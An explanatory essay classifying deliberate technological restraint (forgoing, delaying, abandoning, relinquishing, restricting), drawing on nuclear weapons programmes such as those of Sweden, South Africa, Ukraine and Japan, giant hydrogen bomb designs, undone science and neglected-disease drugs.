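# Deliberate technological restraint: its kinds, agents, means and stages

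## What counts as restraint over a technology

Technological restraint is a decision by an actor, such as a state, a company or a scientific community, not to develop, keep or use a technology, or to limit it, when the actor believes it could go on and has some reason to. Many of the known cases are military. According to Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on "death dust", radioactive material meant as a weapon. The verbs used for restraint, such as forgo, delay, abandon, relinquish and restrict, differ in meaning.

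Restraint is easy to overlook. People remember the weapons that exist, while a weapon that was proposed but never built tends, as Maas observes, to end up in a footnote. But most technologies that don't exist are missing for more ordinary reasons, and a careless observer could credit people with rejecting things they never thought of. So it matters what counts as restraint.

### From idea to scrap

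Historians of technology have for years declined to define the word "technology", as O'Reilly's *Definitions of "Technology"* notes. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist Brian Arthur starts from a technology as a means to a human purpose, which may be a method, a process or a device. His examples range from a roller bearing to a speech recognition algorithm. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes a technology as a "reproducible" configuration of materials, knowledge and infrastructure, meaning one that people can put together again. For sorting cases of restraint, then, the term has to cover artifacts, methods and the ability to make or carry them out. A state that scraps every bomb it owns can still keep the ability to build another if it keeps the engineers who know how. Arthur also held that each component of a technology is itself a small technology,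 a point that Aronson (2010) picks out in a review of the book, so an actor may stop a large project by stopping one part of it.

A technology's life runs from idea through research, development, testing, production, possession, deployment and use to disposal. In *An unearthly spectacle*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2021) follows the very large hydrogen bomb through nearly all of these stages. The idea of using a fission explosion to set off fusion came before the first atomic bomb. By October 1944, researchers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, were doing calculations for bombs of 100 megatons. (A megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb released about 0.015 megatons.) Development took until 1951, when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had a workable design. A test in November 1952 released 10 megatons.

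Production means making a technology in quantity, possession means holding it, and deployment means putting it where someone could use it. The United States produced some 500 Mark 41 hydrogen bombs, according to *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein 2012). Each had a yield of about 25 megatons, and a B-52 bomber could carry two. Nobody has yet used a hydrogen bomb in war.

The stages don't always come in that order, and an actor can skip some. The United States fielded the Mark 41 without ever testing it at full strength. The Soviet Union built Tsar Bomba to a 100-megaton design, tested it at half that yield in October 1961, and did not deploy it. Disposal can also be incomplete. An earlier Soviet superbomb, RDS-202, was ready for testing in the autumn of 1956. Officials postponed the test, sent the bomb to storage in 1957 and decided in 1958 to dismantle it, but they kept the casing.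 The designers of Tsar Bomba came across it a few years later, and its enormous size apparently encouraged them to pursue a full-size test.

Stopping a technology early usually prevents the later stages too. In *Resisted Technological Temptation*, a case study for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) examines stratospheric aerosol injection, a scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. He finds opposition to publishing papers on it, testing it outdoors and implementing it. Until 2006 a taboo kept the literature down to one or two papers a year. Then Crutzen, a prominent journal editor, broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. But researchers tried only twice between 2010 and March 2023 to run an outdoor experiment, and neither attempt went ahead. Large countries seem unwilling to adopt a method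 without such trials. Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. If those figures are anywhere near right, cost did not stop the technology.

The stage of restraint also affects what people can find out later. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of abandoned AI systems, points out that a system never reaches the public if its makers abandon it before or during development, and that researchers have neglected such cases.

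### The minimum

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave a spare account of refraining in 1963, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. To refrain from bringing something about is to be able to bring it about and not to do so. In symbols, with BA for "brings it about that" and AB for "is able to bring it about that":

RF p = ¬BA p ∧ AB p

Von Wright's formula covers far too much when applied to technology. People wove cloth for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a device that carries the thread across the loom, appeared in 1733. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) distinguishes technologies that a civilisation never invented from those it invented but did not deploy, and gives the wheel in Mesoamerica and iced drinks in Europe as examples of the first kind. Under the formula, everyone in these examples refrained if they had the ability.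 Yet nothing suggests that generations of weavers considered and rejected the shuttle.

An absence counts as restraint, at a minimum, when four things are true of some particular actor:

1. It saw the option.
2. It believed the option feasible.
3. It had an incentive to proceed.
4. It decided not to, or not to go as far as it could.

The second condition concerns belief because actors decide based on what they think is possible. A government shows restraint when it drops a weapon it expects to work, but not when it drops one it believes unworkable, even if that belief is wrong. Telling the two apart decades later is difficult. Maas warns that observers tend to explain restraint away by assuming that the technology was never viable and that the state would have raced for it otherwise. He also concedes that in some of his own cases the people in charge do seem to have thought the technology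 unviable or too costly. The cases where they thought it unviable should come off the list. Those involving cost are harder to classify. An actor that cannot pay has nothing to decide, but one that can pay and prefers to spend the money elsewhere may still qualify, since the third condition requires only some reason to go on, not an overwhelming one.

The actor who holds back must have that reason itself. Human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from the earlier date. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this uncertainty about who could capture the value as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases, which include these trials, show strong resistance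 to temptation. This serious doubt applies to any technology whose benefits are spread across the public.

The decision can sometimes be traced to a meeting. *The Soviet InterNyet* recounts that on 1 October 1970 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov met the Politburo in the Kremlin to discuss OGAS, a national computer network that Maas includes among the technologies people deliberately dropped. English sawmills are a harder case. Inventors and investors left mechanised mills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Parliament did not restrain the mills, but an investor who considered building one and decided against it for fear of the law did make a choice. Whether there was a decision therefore depends on whose conduct one is asking about.

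### Two definitions

Maas defines restraint as "a decision to withhold indefinitely from the development, or at least deployment" of a technology, whatever the motive. His cases include hovertrains, which France abandoned because of conflicts of interest among the state elite, and weapons that governments gave up out of concern about risk.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects a narrower set of cases, in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. The group uses this restriction because it wants to know whether ethical worries, or risks to other people, can outweigh a large concrete incentive. A company that drops a product for fear of being sued doesn't count, because the lawsuit would affect the company directly.

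Maas therefore counts the hovertrain as restraint, but it is not a resisted temptation in AI Impacts' sense. The same is provisionally true of Excalibur, an American project for a space-based missile defence. Maas lists it among the systems that the United States gave up over risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts it outside the resisted temptations, in a group for other failures to pursue one's selfish interest. AI Impacts marks that group as uninvestigated, so a closer look at why the project ended may remove the disagreement.

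AI Impacts sets a looser standard for duration than Maas does. It also counts actors who showed "hesitation or caution", or who only went slower. It therefore includes the COVID challenge trials, even though researchers eventually ran one, after several vaccines had already gone through conventional testing. Maas's "indefinitely" would exclude this case, and he discusses delay separately.

The broader definition seems better for distinguishing kinds of restraint, because its four minimum conditions leave motive and duration to be settled case by case. Maas himself says the exact reasons for holding back can be difficult to determine, so a classification that starts with motives relies on uncertain evidence. People who stop a project also often don't say how long they intend to stop.

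### Six questions and a very large bomb

Once a case passes the minimum, six questions place it among the others:

1. What does the actor hold back: a device, a method, some knowledge, the ability to build?
2. At which stage of the technology's life?
3. How widely? The answer may be a whole field, one application, or only what lies above some level.
4. For how long? Bans, moratoria and pauses differ here.
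5. Who holds back, and against whom? The Chamberlens, the family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s, used the instrument themselves and kept it from everybody else.
6. By what means, such as a law, a treaty, a budget, a taboo or plain secrecy?

In July 1954, for example, Teller presented two new bomb designs from his laboratory at Livermore to the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. Gnomon would yield 1,000 megatons and was meant to set off Sundial, which would yield 10,000 megatons, about 670,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. A 1963 study suggested that a weapon of that size, exploding 28 miles up, could start fires across an area 500 miles wide. One committee member objected that it would contaminate the earth, according to minutes that Wellerstein quotes, and the chairman, I. I. Rabi, called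 the talk an "advertising stunt". Rabi was wrong, because Livermore worked on Gnomon for several years and produced at least 40 reports by March 1955. It planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never took place.

The United States limited the size of its bombs but kept using the method in which one explosive stage sets off the next. Gnomon stopped between development and testing, and Sundial seems never to have got beyond paper. The restraint was very narrow. At its peak in 1960, the American stockpile totalled about 20,000 megatons, equal to two Sundials, spread across tens of thousands of smaller weapons.

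In 1958 the US Air Force asked for a study of weapons between 100 and 1,000 megatons. Its staff concluded that using a 1,000-megaton weapon "might be feasible but not desirable", and in April 1959 the Air Force Council postponed taking a position. In October 1961, as the Soviet Union prepared to explode Tsar Bomba, Livermore scientists wanted bombs of up to 1,000 megatons reconsidered. Nobody set a duration for the postponement, which has now lasted more than 65 years.

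At least until 1963, American officials, officers and scientists were holding back their own side. The means were a sceptical committee, a test that didn't happen and a council that put off its decision. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union bound each other through the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which ended their testing in the atmosphere and left no practical way to test such a large bomb. An underground test has to contain the whole fireball, and the fireball of even a 50-megaton weapon has a radius of about three miles.

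It is not obvious that this case meets the minimum. Teller saw the option, and his laboratory took at least the Gnomon half of it seriously, but the evidence of an incentive to build it is weaker. A 10-megaton bomb does medium blast damage out to 9.4 miles and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3, so ten times the energy, at roughly ten times the weight, damages between four and five times the area. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, did press for a 60-megaton weapon in the late 1950s, but Wellerstein mentions no military request for a 10,000-megaton one, and no order cancelling Sundial. He concludes that both countries passed up the giant bombs because they were hard to use and made the arms race look ridiculous, not because anyone was put off by their explosive power.

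Maas is probably right to count the case, but a stronger example is the 1,000-megaton class of weapons, which the Air Force studied, thought possible and set aside. This example fits AI Impacts' definition badly. The closest motive to the kind the definition requires is the Air Force's worry that lethal radioactivity would drift beyond the enemy's borders.

Teller's bomb fits the view of restraint as a choice, in which someone who could have gone ahead decided not to. Other writers start from an absence that nobody chose, such as "undone science", the research that some group needs and no one carries out. On the view of restraint as withdrawal, the central case is a technology that people already use and have to stop using. Where restraint means denial, one party decides that another must go without. For example, American law requires a company to get an export licence before it shares controlled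 technology with a foreign national. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this rule as a precedent.

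## Forgoing, delaying, abandoning, relinquishing and restricting

In the 1960s, forecasters expected dozens of countries to acquire nuclear weapons, but only ten ever have. A lack of ability does not explain the gap. Whitlark and Mehta's *Hedging Our Bets* (2019) counts 32 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, the two ways to make the explosive material. That leaves 22 states that got past the main technical bottleneck and never had a bomb, which is the best evidence that restraint can be a choice. Maas argues that the record of restraint is better than a calculation of national interest would predict, and better than people at the time expected.

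One objection to this conclusion credits the United States. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official, attributes the slow spread of the bomb mainly to a political climate that Washington created. But such pressure changes a government's incentives, and the government still makes the decision. A stronger objection is that these states did not want the bomb. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019), Levite argues that intelligence estimates, and many academic studies after them, ascribed an intent to build weapons to states that had little or none. A state that never wanted a weapon does not meet the minimum for restraint. The 22 are therefore an upper limit on the number of states that chose restraint, and the argument for choice has to rest on those that meet the minimum.

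### Four questions to ask of a decision

Even those countries did different things. To tell them apart, one should first name the object and the date, because a government can drop one thing and postpone another in the same vote. Then one can ask, in order:

1. Did the actor already hold the capability?
2. Had work or use begun?
3. Did the actor intend to return, or expressly keep the step open?
4. Did some use remain allowed?

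| Decision | Already held? | Work or use begun? | Return intended or kept open? | Some use still allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgo | No | No | No | No |
| Abandon | No, or held and kept | Yes | No | No |
| Relinquish | Yes, and given up | Usually | No | No |
| Delay | Either | Either | Yes | Not of the postponed step |
| Restrict | Either | Either | Either | Yes |

The answers to the first two questions distinguish forgoing, abandoning and relinquishing. If the answer to the third is yes, the decision is a delay, whatever the first two answers were. If the answer to the fourth is yes, it is a restriction. A decision can be both a delay and a restriction, as with a two-year limit on who may use a drug.

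Abandoning and relinquishing are easy to confuse when the actor already has the technology. An air force that stops seeding clouds to flood enemy roads, but keeps the aircraft and the chemicals, has abandoned a use. It relinquishes the capability only if it gets rid of the means. (Bill Joy's "relinquishment", from an essay of 2000, is wider: he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, whether or not anyone has them yet.)

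Most of the difficulty in classifying cases comes from judging intentions. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, but any of them can withdraw on national security grounds with ninety days' notice. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, explain that this right was part of the bargain, because governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the option for an extreme emergency. If a legal right to reverse the decision were enough for a yes to the third question, nearly every non-nuclear state would count as delaying, which seems wrong for most of them. A better test is whether the decision itself reserved the option of taking the step later, for instance by setting a date for another vote or by paying a team to reduce the time needed to resume.

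### How nuclear scholars describe it

Political scientists have developed finer terms for nuclear weapons than anyone has for other technologies. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) divided the path to the bomb into three stages: exploring, pursuing and acquiring. With "not interested" added for all other countries, this coding became a standard that others could test against. PNNL, an American national laboratory, used it as the correct answers when checking how well a computer model would have predicted countries' past behaviour.

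Forgoing, abandoning and relinquishing can be distinguished fairly well by the stage at which a state stops. A state that stops while exploring a weapon forgoes it, one that stops while pursuing it abandons a programme, and one that stops after acquiring it has a weapon to relinquish. The line between exploring and pursuing is blurred in practice, because a feasibility study is also work towards the weapon.

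Levite's term "nuclear reversal" covers states that started towards a bomb and then turned back. His term "nuclear hedging" describes a national strategy between pursuing weapons and rolling a programme back. In their 2026 paper, Levite and Dalton describe a hedging state as one that develops the capabilities it would need for a bomb but chooses to hold back for now. Hedging is therefore a form of delay in which the state deliberately keeps open the option of going further.

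They distinguish hedging from latency and from threshold status. Latency, as they use the word, is an unintended by-product of building up advanced nuclear technology for peaceful purposes or for military purposes other than nuclear weapons. A threshold state has gone further than an ordinary hedger and could produce at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Some states have gone past the threshold by making the cores and components but leaving them unassembled, as India and Pakistan did in the 1990s, which people in the field call being a "screwdriver turn away".

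Not everybody uses the terms this way. Whitlark and Mehta define latency by equipment alone, so a state with an enrichment plant is latent in their sense whatever its leaders want. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, lists hedging as one of four strategies for getting the bomb, along with sprinting, hiding and pursuing it under the protection of a powerful ally. Narang thus classes hedging as proliferation, while Levite discusses it alongside restraint. Both descriptions can be correct, because a hedger holds back from the weapon while working on the means to make it. Which of these matters more depends on whether one is asking about the bomb or about the plutonium.

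### Sweden, South Africa, Ukraine and Japan

Sweden made four of the five kinds of decision about the atomic bomb in about twelve years. Within weeks of Hiroshima, its military leaders asked the defence research agency, FOA, to look into the new technology. From 1949 FOA worked with a government-controlled company whose reactors were meant to both serve a civilian power programme and supply weapons-grade plutonium. By 1955 FOA had concluded that Sweden could make a bomb once it had the plutonium, and its scientists designed a programme for 100 tactical weapons.

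Prime Minister Tage Erlander led a party that could not agree on whether Sweden should build nuclear weapons. In February 1956 he persuaded its board to delay a decision until 1958, according to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019). In July 1958 parliament delayed the decision again and restricted research by its purpose, giving more money to "protection" research, meaning work on how to survive a nuclear attack. At the end of 1959 a party committee said that parliament could wait until at least the mid-1960s, and recommended that nobody do research aimed directly at making the weapons.

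FOA studied weapon designs anyway and estimated what the bombs would cost. Jonter thinks protection research served in practice as cover for preparations that would let Sweden move quickly if the policy changed. The policy, called "freedom of action", is a clear example of hedging.

In August 1968 Sweden signed the NPT and formally gave up its nuclear weapons programme. It still had no plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, no secure supply of heavy water for its reactors and no aircraft fully adapted to carry the bomb. Sweden therefore abandoned its preparations and forwent the weapon, but it did not relinquish a capability, since it had never had one.

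Sweden's incentive to build a bomb had weakened, but someone still had to decide whether to build one. The United States had lowered the price of enriched uranium, partly to draw countries away from the type of reactor that yields bomb material most easily, and by 1960 it firmly opposed a Swedish bomb. Swedish public support for the nuclear option fell from 40% in 1957 to 17% in 1965. Jonter gives weight to all of this but finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander, who by 1961 had come to believe that the weapon would make Sweden more vulnerable.

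South Africa is a clear case of relinquishing. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) dates its first nuclear weapon to 1979. In November 1989, President F. W. de Klerk decided to abandon production but left the existing arsenal in place. On 26 February 1990, he ordered officials to destroy the six finished weapons and a partly completed seventh, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. International inspectors confirmed the dismantlement in 1993. An earlier episode shows that cancelling one step does not necessarily mean abandoning a programme. In 1977, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert and pressed it to stop. South Africa didn't carry out the test, but it went on to build the bombs in secret.

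Ukraine is harder to classify, because it is unclear what it held. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine. By 1996 Ukraine had transferred all the warheads to Russia. Mariana Budjeryn, who wrote a book about these events, told a Nuclear Threat Initiative seminar that Ukraine's government never had operational control of the weapons and lacked the fuel cycle to sustain an independent programme. On her account, Ukraine gave up "at most, a nuclear option". She also rejects the popular belief that Ukraine had no say, because it claimed the weapons as a successor state, had the industry to act on that claim, though at great expense, and consciously decided to disarm.

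The answer to the first question therefore depends on which object is meant. Ukraine relinquished the warheads, its claim to own them and whatever bargaining power they gave it. It never had the ability to fire them, so it could not relinquish that ability. It also forwent a nuclear weapons programme of its own.

Japan has not had a nuclear weapons programme since the Second World War, but it has had plants for extracting plutonium since the 1970s. Levite and Dalton think it could probably build weapons within months. That puts its technology close to their threshold, but their definition also requires a plan, and they see little public evidence of an active one. So Japan forgoes the weapon but keeps the latent capability. If evidence emerged that officials had kept the plutonium plants running to keep that option open, the answer to the third question would change and Japan would be a hedger,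 even though its technology was the same.

Japan has explicitly forgone nuclear weapons through its Three Non-Nuclear Principles, which are not to possess them, not to produce them and not to permit their introduction into Japan. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament in October 2026 that her government still upheld the principles but that there was room to discuss their wording in the security documents due for revision by the end of the year, as Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) reports. By November the government was considering an exception that would let nuclear weapons enter in an emergency, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The exception would be modelled on a foreign minister's 2010 remark about port calls by American ships. It would turn the third principle from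 a flat refusal into a restriction, but Japan would still forgo nuclear weapons of its own.

### What counts as a programme

Counts of decisions like these vary considerably with how a programme is defined. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, separates states that explored the possibility of a programme from those that launched one. Jo and Gartzke date a programme from when a country's highest decision maker authorises it. Few governments publish such orders, so for states outside the five recognised nuclear powers, Jo and Gartzke use the year in which nuclear activity noticeably increased.

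| Who counts | What a state must have done | States |
|---|---|---|
| Bleek | Explored a nuclear weapons programme | 31 |
| Whitlark and Mehta | Had enrichment or reprocessing, and a weapons programme at some time | 27 |
| Jo and Gartzke | Had a leader authorise a programme, or visibly stepped up nuclear work | 21 |
| Bleek | Launched a weapons programme | 17 |
| Bleek | Acquired deliverable weapons | 10 |

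Even the 17 is not quite firm, since another published summary of Bleek's paper has 16.

Maas's statement that governments abandoned most of the nuclear programmes they started or considered is true of the 31 governments that explored nuclear weapons, 21 of which never acquired one. It is not true of the 17 programmes that were launched, because ten of them produced weapons. Even if South Africa is counted as a case of restraint, only eight of the 17 stopped or turned back. Restraint was therefore the more common outcome only if programmes that were considered but never launched are included.

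Some programmes also ended without their governments choosing to end them. Jo and Gartzke list ten states whose programmes closed before producing a weapon. Germany's and Japan's closed because they lost the Second World War, and Levite and Dalton describe Iraq's as halted by others. The other seven states are Sweden, Yugoslavia, Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil and Romania. Their governments each made some decision to stop, though Taiwan's did so under heavy foreign pressure. Adding South Africa makes eight cases of abandoning or relinquishing out of 21 programmes.

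Levite's list from 2002 is longer. Jo and Gartzke note that he adds states such as Canada, Italy, Norway and Switzerland as having "tried but gave up", and puts Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan under "attained but gave up". Thirteen of his additions are missing from their own list, and including them would raise the total from 21 to 34. Some of these look doubtful as cases of restraint. Whitlark and Mehta say that Canada and the Netherlands, both on Levite's list, never had a weapons programme. Jo and Gartzke leave out Egypt, which Levite includes, because its ambitions never became a programme after it failed to get the large reactors it needed for plutonium. On that account, Egypt was unable to continue rather than choosing to stop. Levite himself later warned about analysts who see weapons intent everywhere, which is a reason to prefer the shorter lists when the subject is restraint.

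Sweden is hard to code for a different reason. Jo and Gartzke list it as having a weapons programme from 1946 to 1969, but the Swedish parliament never voted to build a weapon, and from 1956 Erlander worked to keep the question from coming to a vote. Under a strict rule that a programme starts only when a leader orders the bomb built, Sweden would have had none, and its restraint would count only as forgoing. The looser rule is better here because the reactors and design studies existed, and someone had to stop them.

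### Guns and costs

People often cite Tokugawa Japan to show that a whole society can give up a weapon it has mastered. Maas mentions a 250-year firearms ban under the shoguns, the military rulers who governed from the early 1600s. The best-known account is Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), in which the Japanese took up European firearms in the sixteenth century, made them in great numbers and then went back to the sword. Other historians instead describe a government that controlled who could make and own guns, at a time when demand had fallen because the civil wars were over.

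The four questions have different answers in the two accounts. In both, Japan had the technology and had used it in war. In Perrin's version, warriors and rulers abandoned it, and something close to relinquishing followed as the skills declined. If gunsmiths went on working under official licence and some people still owned guns lawfully, the answer to the fourth question is yes and the shoguns restricted firearms. The fall in demand belongs under neither heading, because a lord with nobody to fight may stop ordering muskets without anyone having decided anything about guns. The word "ban" conflates what the government did with the effects of peace. "Restricting" is the safer label for the government's part, because it does not require the guns to have disappeared.

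Other programmes end for several reasons at once. Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to both risk and cost. To find out whether a concern such as risk accounts for the decision, one asks whether the actor would have continued, at the same cost, without that concern.

### If everything gets built in the end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", as Anders Sandberg presents it in *Differential Technology Development*, holds that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. If the conjecture is true, every decision never to build something only postpones it, whatever the people who made the decision intended. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before helicopters arrived. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable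 mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Canada prohibited margarine in 1886, which might have looked like forgoing until the prohibition ended in 1949.

This doesn't follow for a particular actor. Bostrom's claim concerns what somebody, somewhere, will eventually be able to do, and Sweden has still forgone the bomb even though North Korea has it. Sandberg also reads the conjecture more loosely than it sounds. He concedes that even some fairly simple machines will never exist, since the number of possible machines is enormous and resources are finite. He cares whether an advanced civilisation could get a missing capability if it needed or wanted it. Japan has no nuclear weapons today but comes close to meeting that standard for them. So the conjecture could be true of a world in which every country could build the bomb and none ever did.

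Classifying decisions without regard to their final outcomes is also more practical. In late 1964 Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri of India authorised a project to develop a nuclear explosive. Indira Gandhi revoked it in 1966. Some of the scientists carried on without permission, and in 1972 she authorised another project, which led to an explosion in 1974. If outcomes decided the label, her 1966 order would have counted as an abandonment for six years and then been reclassified as a delay. Every case of forgoing would be open to the same revision, so no such label could ever be final. It is simpler to say that she abandoned one project and later started another. Evidence that she had planned in 1966 to resume would be a reason to change the label, because her decision would then have been to delay.

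The conjecture still has some force when the actor is everybody. Suppose all governments agreed never to develop some technology, but also believed that someone would eventually develop it anyway. They could hardly intend "never". At most they could intend to hold out as long as possible, which counts as a delay under the third question. Sandberg is pessimistic about holding out where a technology is cheap, easy to spread and hard to monitor, but he thinks the danger of world-ending inventions is a good reason to try to keep the conjecture from coming true.

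Delay would still be worthwhile in such a world, because the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do. Sandberg gives the example of vaccination. He sees no strong reason why people had to invent it after long sea voyages began, and if it had come first, it could have prevented the massive pandemics that ships brought to the Americas.

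## Missing research that nobody decided to forgo

Europeans developed vaccination only after their long sea voyages because they hadn't thought of it earlier, not because they chose to wait. Most missing knowledge is probably like this. Scientists could carry out far more studies than anyone can pay for, and a committee choosing among two hundred proposals never considers the thousands that nobody wrote. Restraint requires a particular actor who decided against the option, and for most missing research there is no such actor.

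The argument is harder to make about research that people have asked for but not got, which sociologists call "undone science". *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines it as research that institutions leave unfunded, incomplete or generally ignored, but that social movements or civil society organisations often think deserves more work. Residents beside a refinery, for example, may want to know whether its emissions make them ill. They have thought of the study and have every reason to do it, but they have no laboratory or money. The agency that has both may never have considered the study, or may have no reason to do it. All the conditions for restraint can therefore be present without any single actor meeting all of them.

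### How research goes missing

Funding priorities are the most obvious mechanism. Frickel and colleagues argue that because elites set the agenda for public and private funders, and because research is expensive, knowledge tends to reflect the interests of privileged groups. They support this with four case studies based mainly on interviews and fieldwork. They chose cases where they had already found undone science, so the studies can show how it arises but not how common it is.

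One of the four doesn't fit a simple division between elites and the public. Sahra Gibbon interviewed more than 45 people at a British breast cancer charity and ran five focus groups. Most of the supporters she met raised money for basic genetics and thought it wrong to tell scientists what to study. Environmental causes of the disease stayed at the margins despite thirty years of activism, and only a minority of campaigners thought anything was missing.

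The same case shows the effect of disciplinary habit. Breast cancer researchers have mostly looked for causes in genes and lifestyle, so a proposal about pollution looks odd to the people who review it. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman noted in 1978 that scientists' theoretical commitments can lead them to judge a known gap not worth filling. A reviewer who does so has made a decision, though usually about scientific merit. (Joanna Kempner's interviews with scientists who avoided topics they thought taboo, another of the four studies, concern a more personal kind of choice.)

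Rules about data can leave a question unanswered even when someone has started collecting evidence. Gwen Ottinger volunteered for two years with environmental groups in California and Louisiana that helped refineries' neighbours sample the air. The neighbours used cheap devices, called buckets, that collected a few minutes of air, for instance while a plant was burning off gas. But regulators who want a broad picture sample for 24 hours every sixth day, and Louisiana's legal limits are averages over eight hours or a year.

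The activists' laboratories used the same federal method of analysis as the regulators, which gave the results some standing. After residents of Norco, Louisiana, recorded very high concentrations of toxic compounds, Shell Chemical began an extensive monitoring programme in 2002. But when activists announced that benzene near another refinery had reached 29 times the legal limit, officials rightly rejected such comparisons, because a sample taken over a few minutes is poor evidence of an average. The residents also wanted to know whether short peaks harm health, and that question stayed open because Shell's programme, too, measured long-term averages.

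Jeff Howard's study of the chemical industry shows how industry influence works over decades. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, a US-Canadian advisory body, proposed that industry give up most major uses of chlorine. They wanted regulators to presume the whole class of chlorinated substances dangerous. The industry and both governments stuck to testing one substance at a time, and the proposal lapsed in the mid-1990s. Because companies had long put their research money into chlorine, few chemists were working on alternatives that might otherwise exist by now, even if nobody ever rejected them.

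Howard also found a research gap that funding could not have closed. Testing substances one at a time suggests that somebody will eventually identify all the harmful ones, but there are tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands, counting by-products and breakdown products. Frickel and colleagues call this "undoable science". A government that doesn't attempt this task because it recognises that it is impossible is not exercising restraint.

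### Drugs for neglected diseases

Unprofitable markets are the last mechanism and the best quantified. "Neglected diseases", such as malaria, tuberculosis and sleeping sickness, mainly affect people in poor countries. Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2013), in *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)*, searched regulators' databases for new products against 49 of them. Together these 49 diseases caused about 11% of the world's disease burden in 2004, measured in years of healthy life lost to illness and early death.

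A later survey covered 2012 to 2018. According to Infection Control Today, it put the share of new products between the two earlier figures of 1.1% and 4.3%. It found no new chemical entity (a drug with a new active substance) for the neglected tropical diseases, which exclude malaria and tuberculosis.

Sullivan (2025), who works for a non-profit drug developer, gives the most recent count in *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*. He finds 13 new US approvals since 2008 for neglected tropical diseases, malaria and tuberculosis, against more than 1,000 new chemical entities for other conditions. The second number looks too high. *Advancing Health Through Innovation*, the annual report of the US regulator, the FDA, lists 46 novel drugs for 2025, and seventeen years at that pace would give fewer than 800. These diseases' share of new approvals is therefore probably nearer 2% than 1%.

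| Period | What the count covers | For neglected diseases |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–99 (history) | New therapeutic products | 1.1% |
| 2000–11 (history) | New products, including new uses and formulations | 37 of 850 (4%) |
| 2000–11 (history) | New chemical entities only | 4 of 336 (1%) |
| Since 2008 | US approvals | 13, or roughly 2% |

The counts differ too much in what they include to show a trend, but all fall far below the diseases' share of the burden.

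The number of patients doesn't explain the shortfall. *Profits First, Health Second* reports that companies spent $580 million on neglected diseases in 2021 and $35.3 billion on rare ones, though about a billion people have a neglected tropical disease and at most 446 million have a rare one. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* recounts how patient associations won medical and political attention for rare diseases, which had long been neglected too. Half of the drugs on the FDA's 2025 list have its rare-disease designation.

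A drug can be missing without anybody having decided against developing it. By Pedrique and colleagues' count, 13 of the 49 diseases had serious gaps in treatment or prevention and no clinical research under way in 2011. One was mycetoma, a chronic infection that destroys tissue. No company may well ever have considered a new mycetoma drug and turned it down.

But some individual drugs disappeared because someone decided to stop making them. In the late 1990s doctors treated sleeping sickness with melarsoprol, an arsenic compound that killed about one patient in 20. A safer drug existed, but its manufacturer had stopped making it in 1995 because it earned no profit, according to *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026). The decision ended production of a technology already in use, but it is doubtful that this counts as restraint,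 because a company losing money on a product may have had no reason to continue.

### Four look-alikes

Four different histories can leave the same gap:

- In neglect, the gap is a by-product of decisions about other things.
- In deliberate ignorance, an actor that could find something out avoids doing so because the answer might be costly or unwelcome.
- In suppression, one party stops, hides or punishes research that another party wants to do or has done.
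- In restraint, an actor holds back its own work.

Manufactured ignorance resembles suppression but works by adding research. Historians such as Robert Proctor have described how industries paid for contrarian studies to keep a scientific question looking unsettled. The public can end up knowing less even as more papers are published. *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* points out that missing research on a product's risks often coincides with plentiful industry-funded research supporting its safety. That pattern is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove intent, because a company has to test its product to sell it and has no similar reason to fund research into its critics' questions.

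Four tests help to tell the histories apart.

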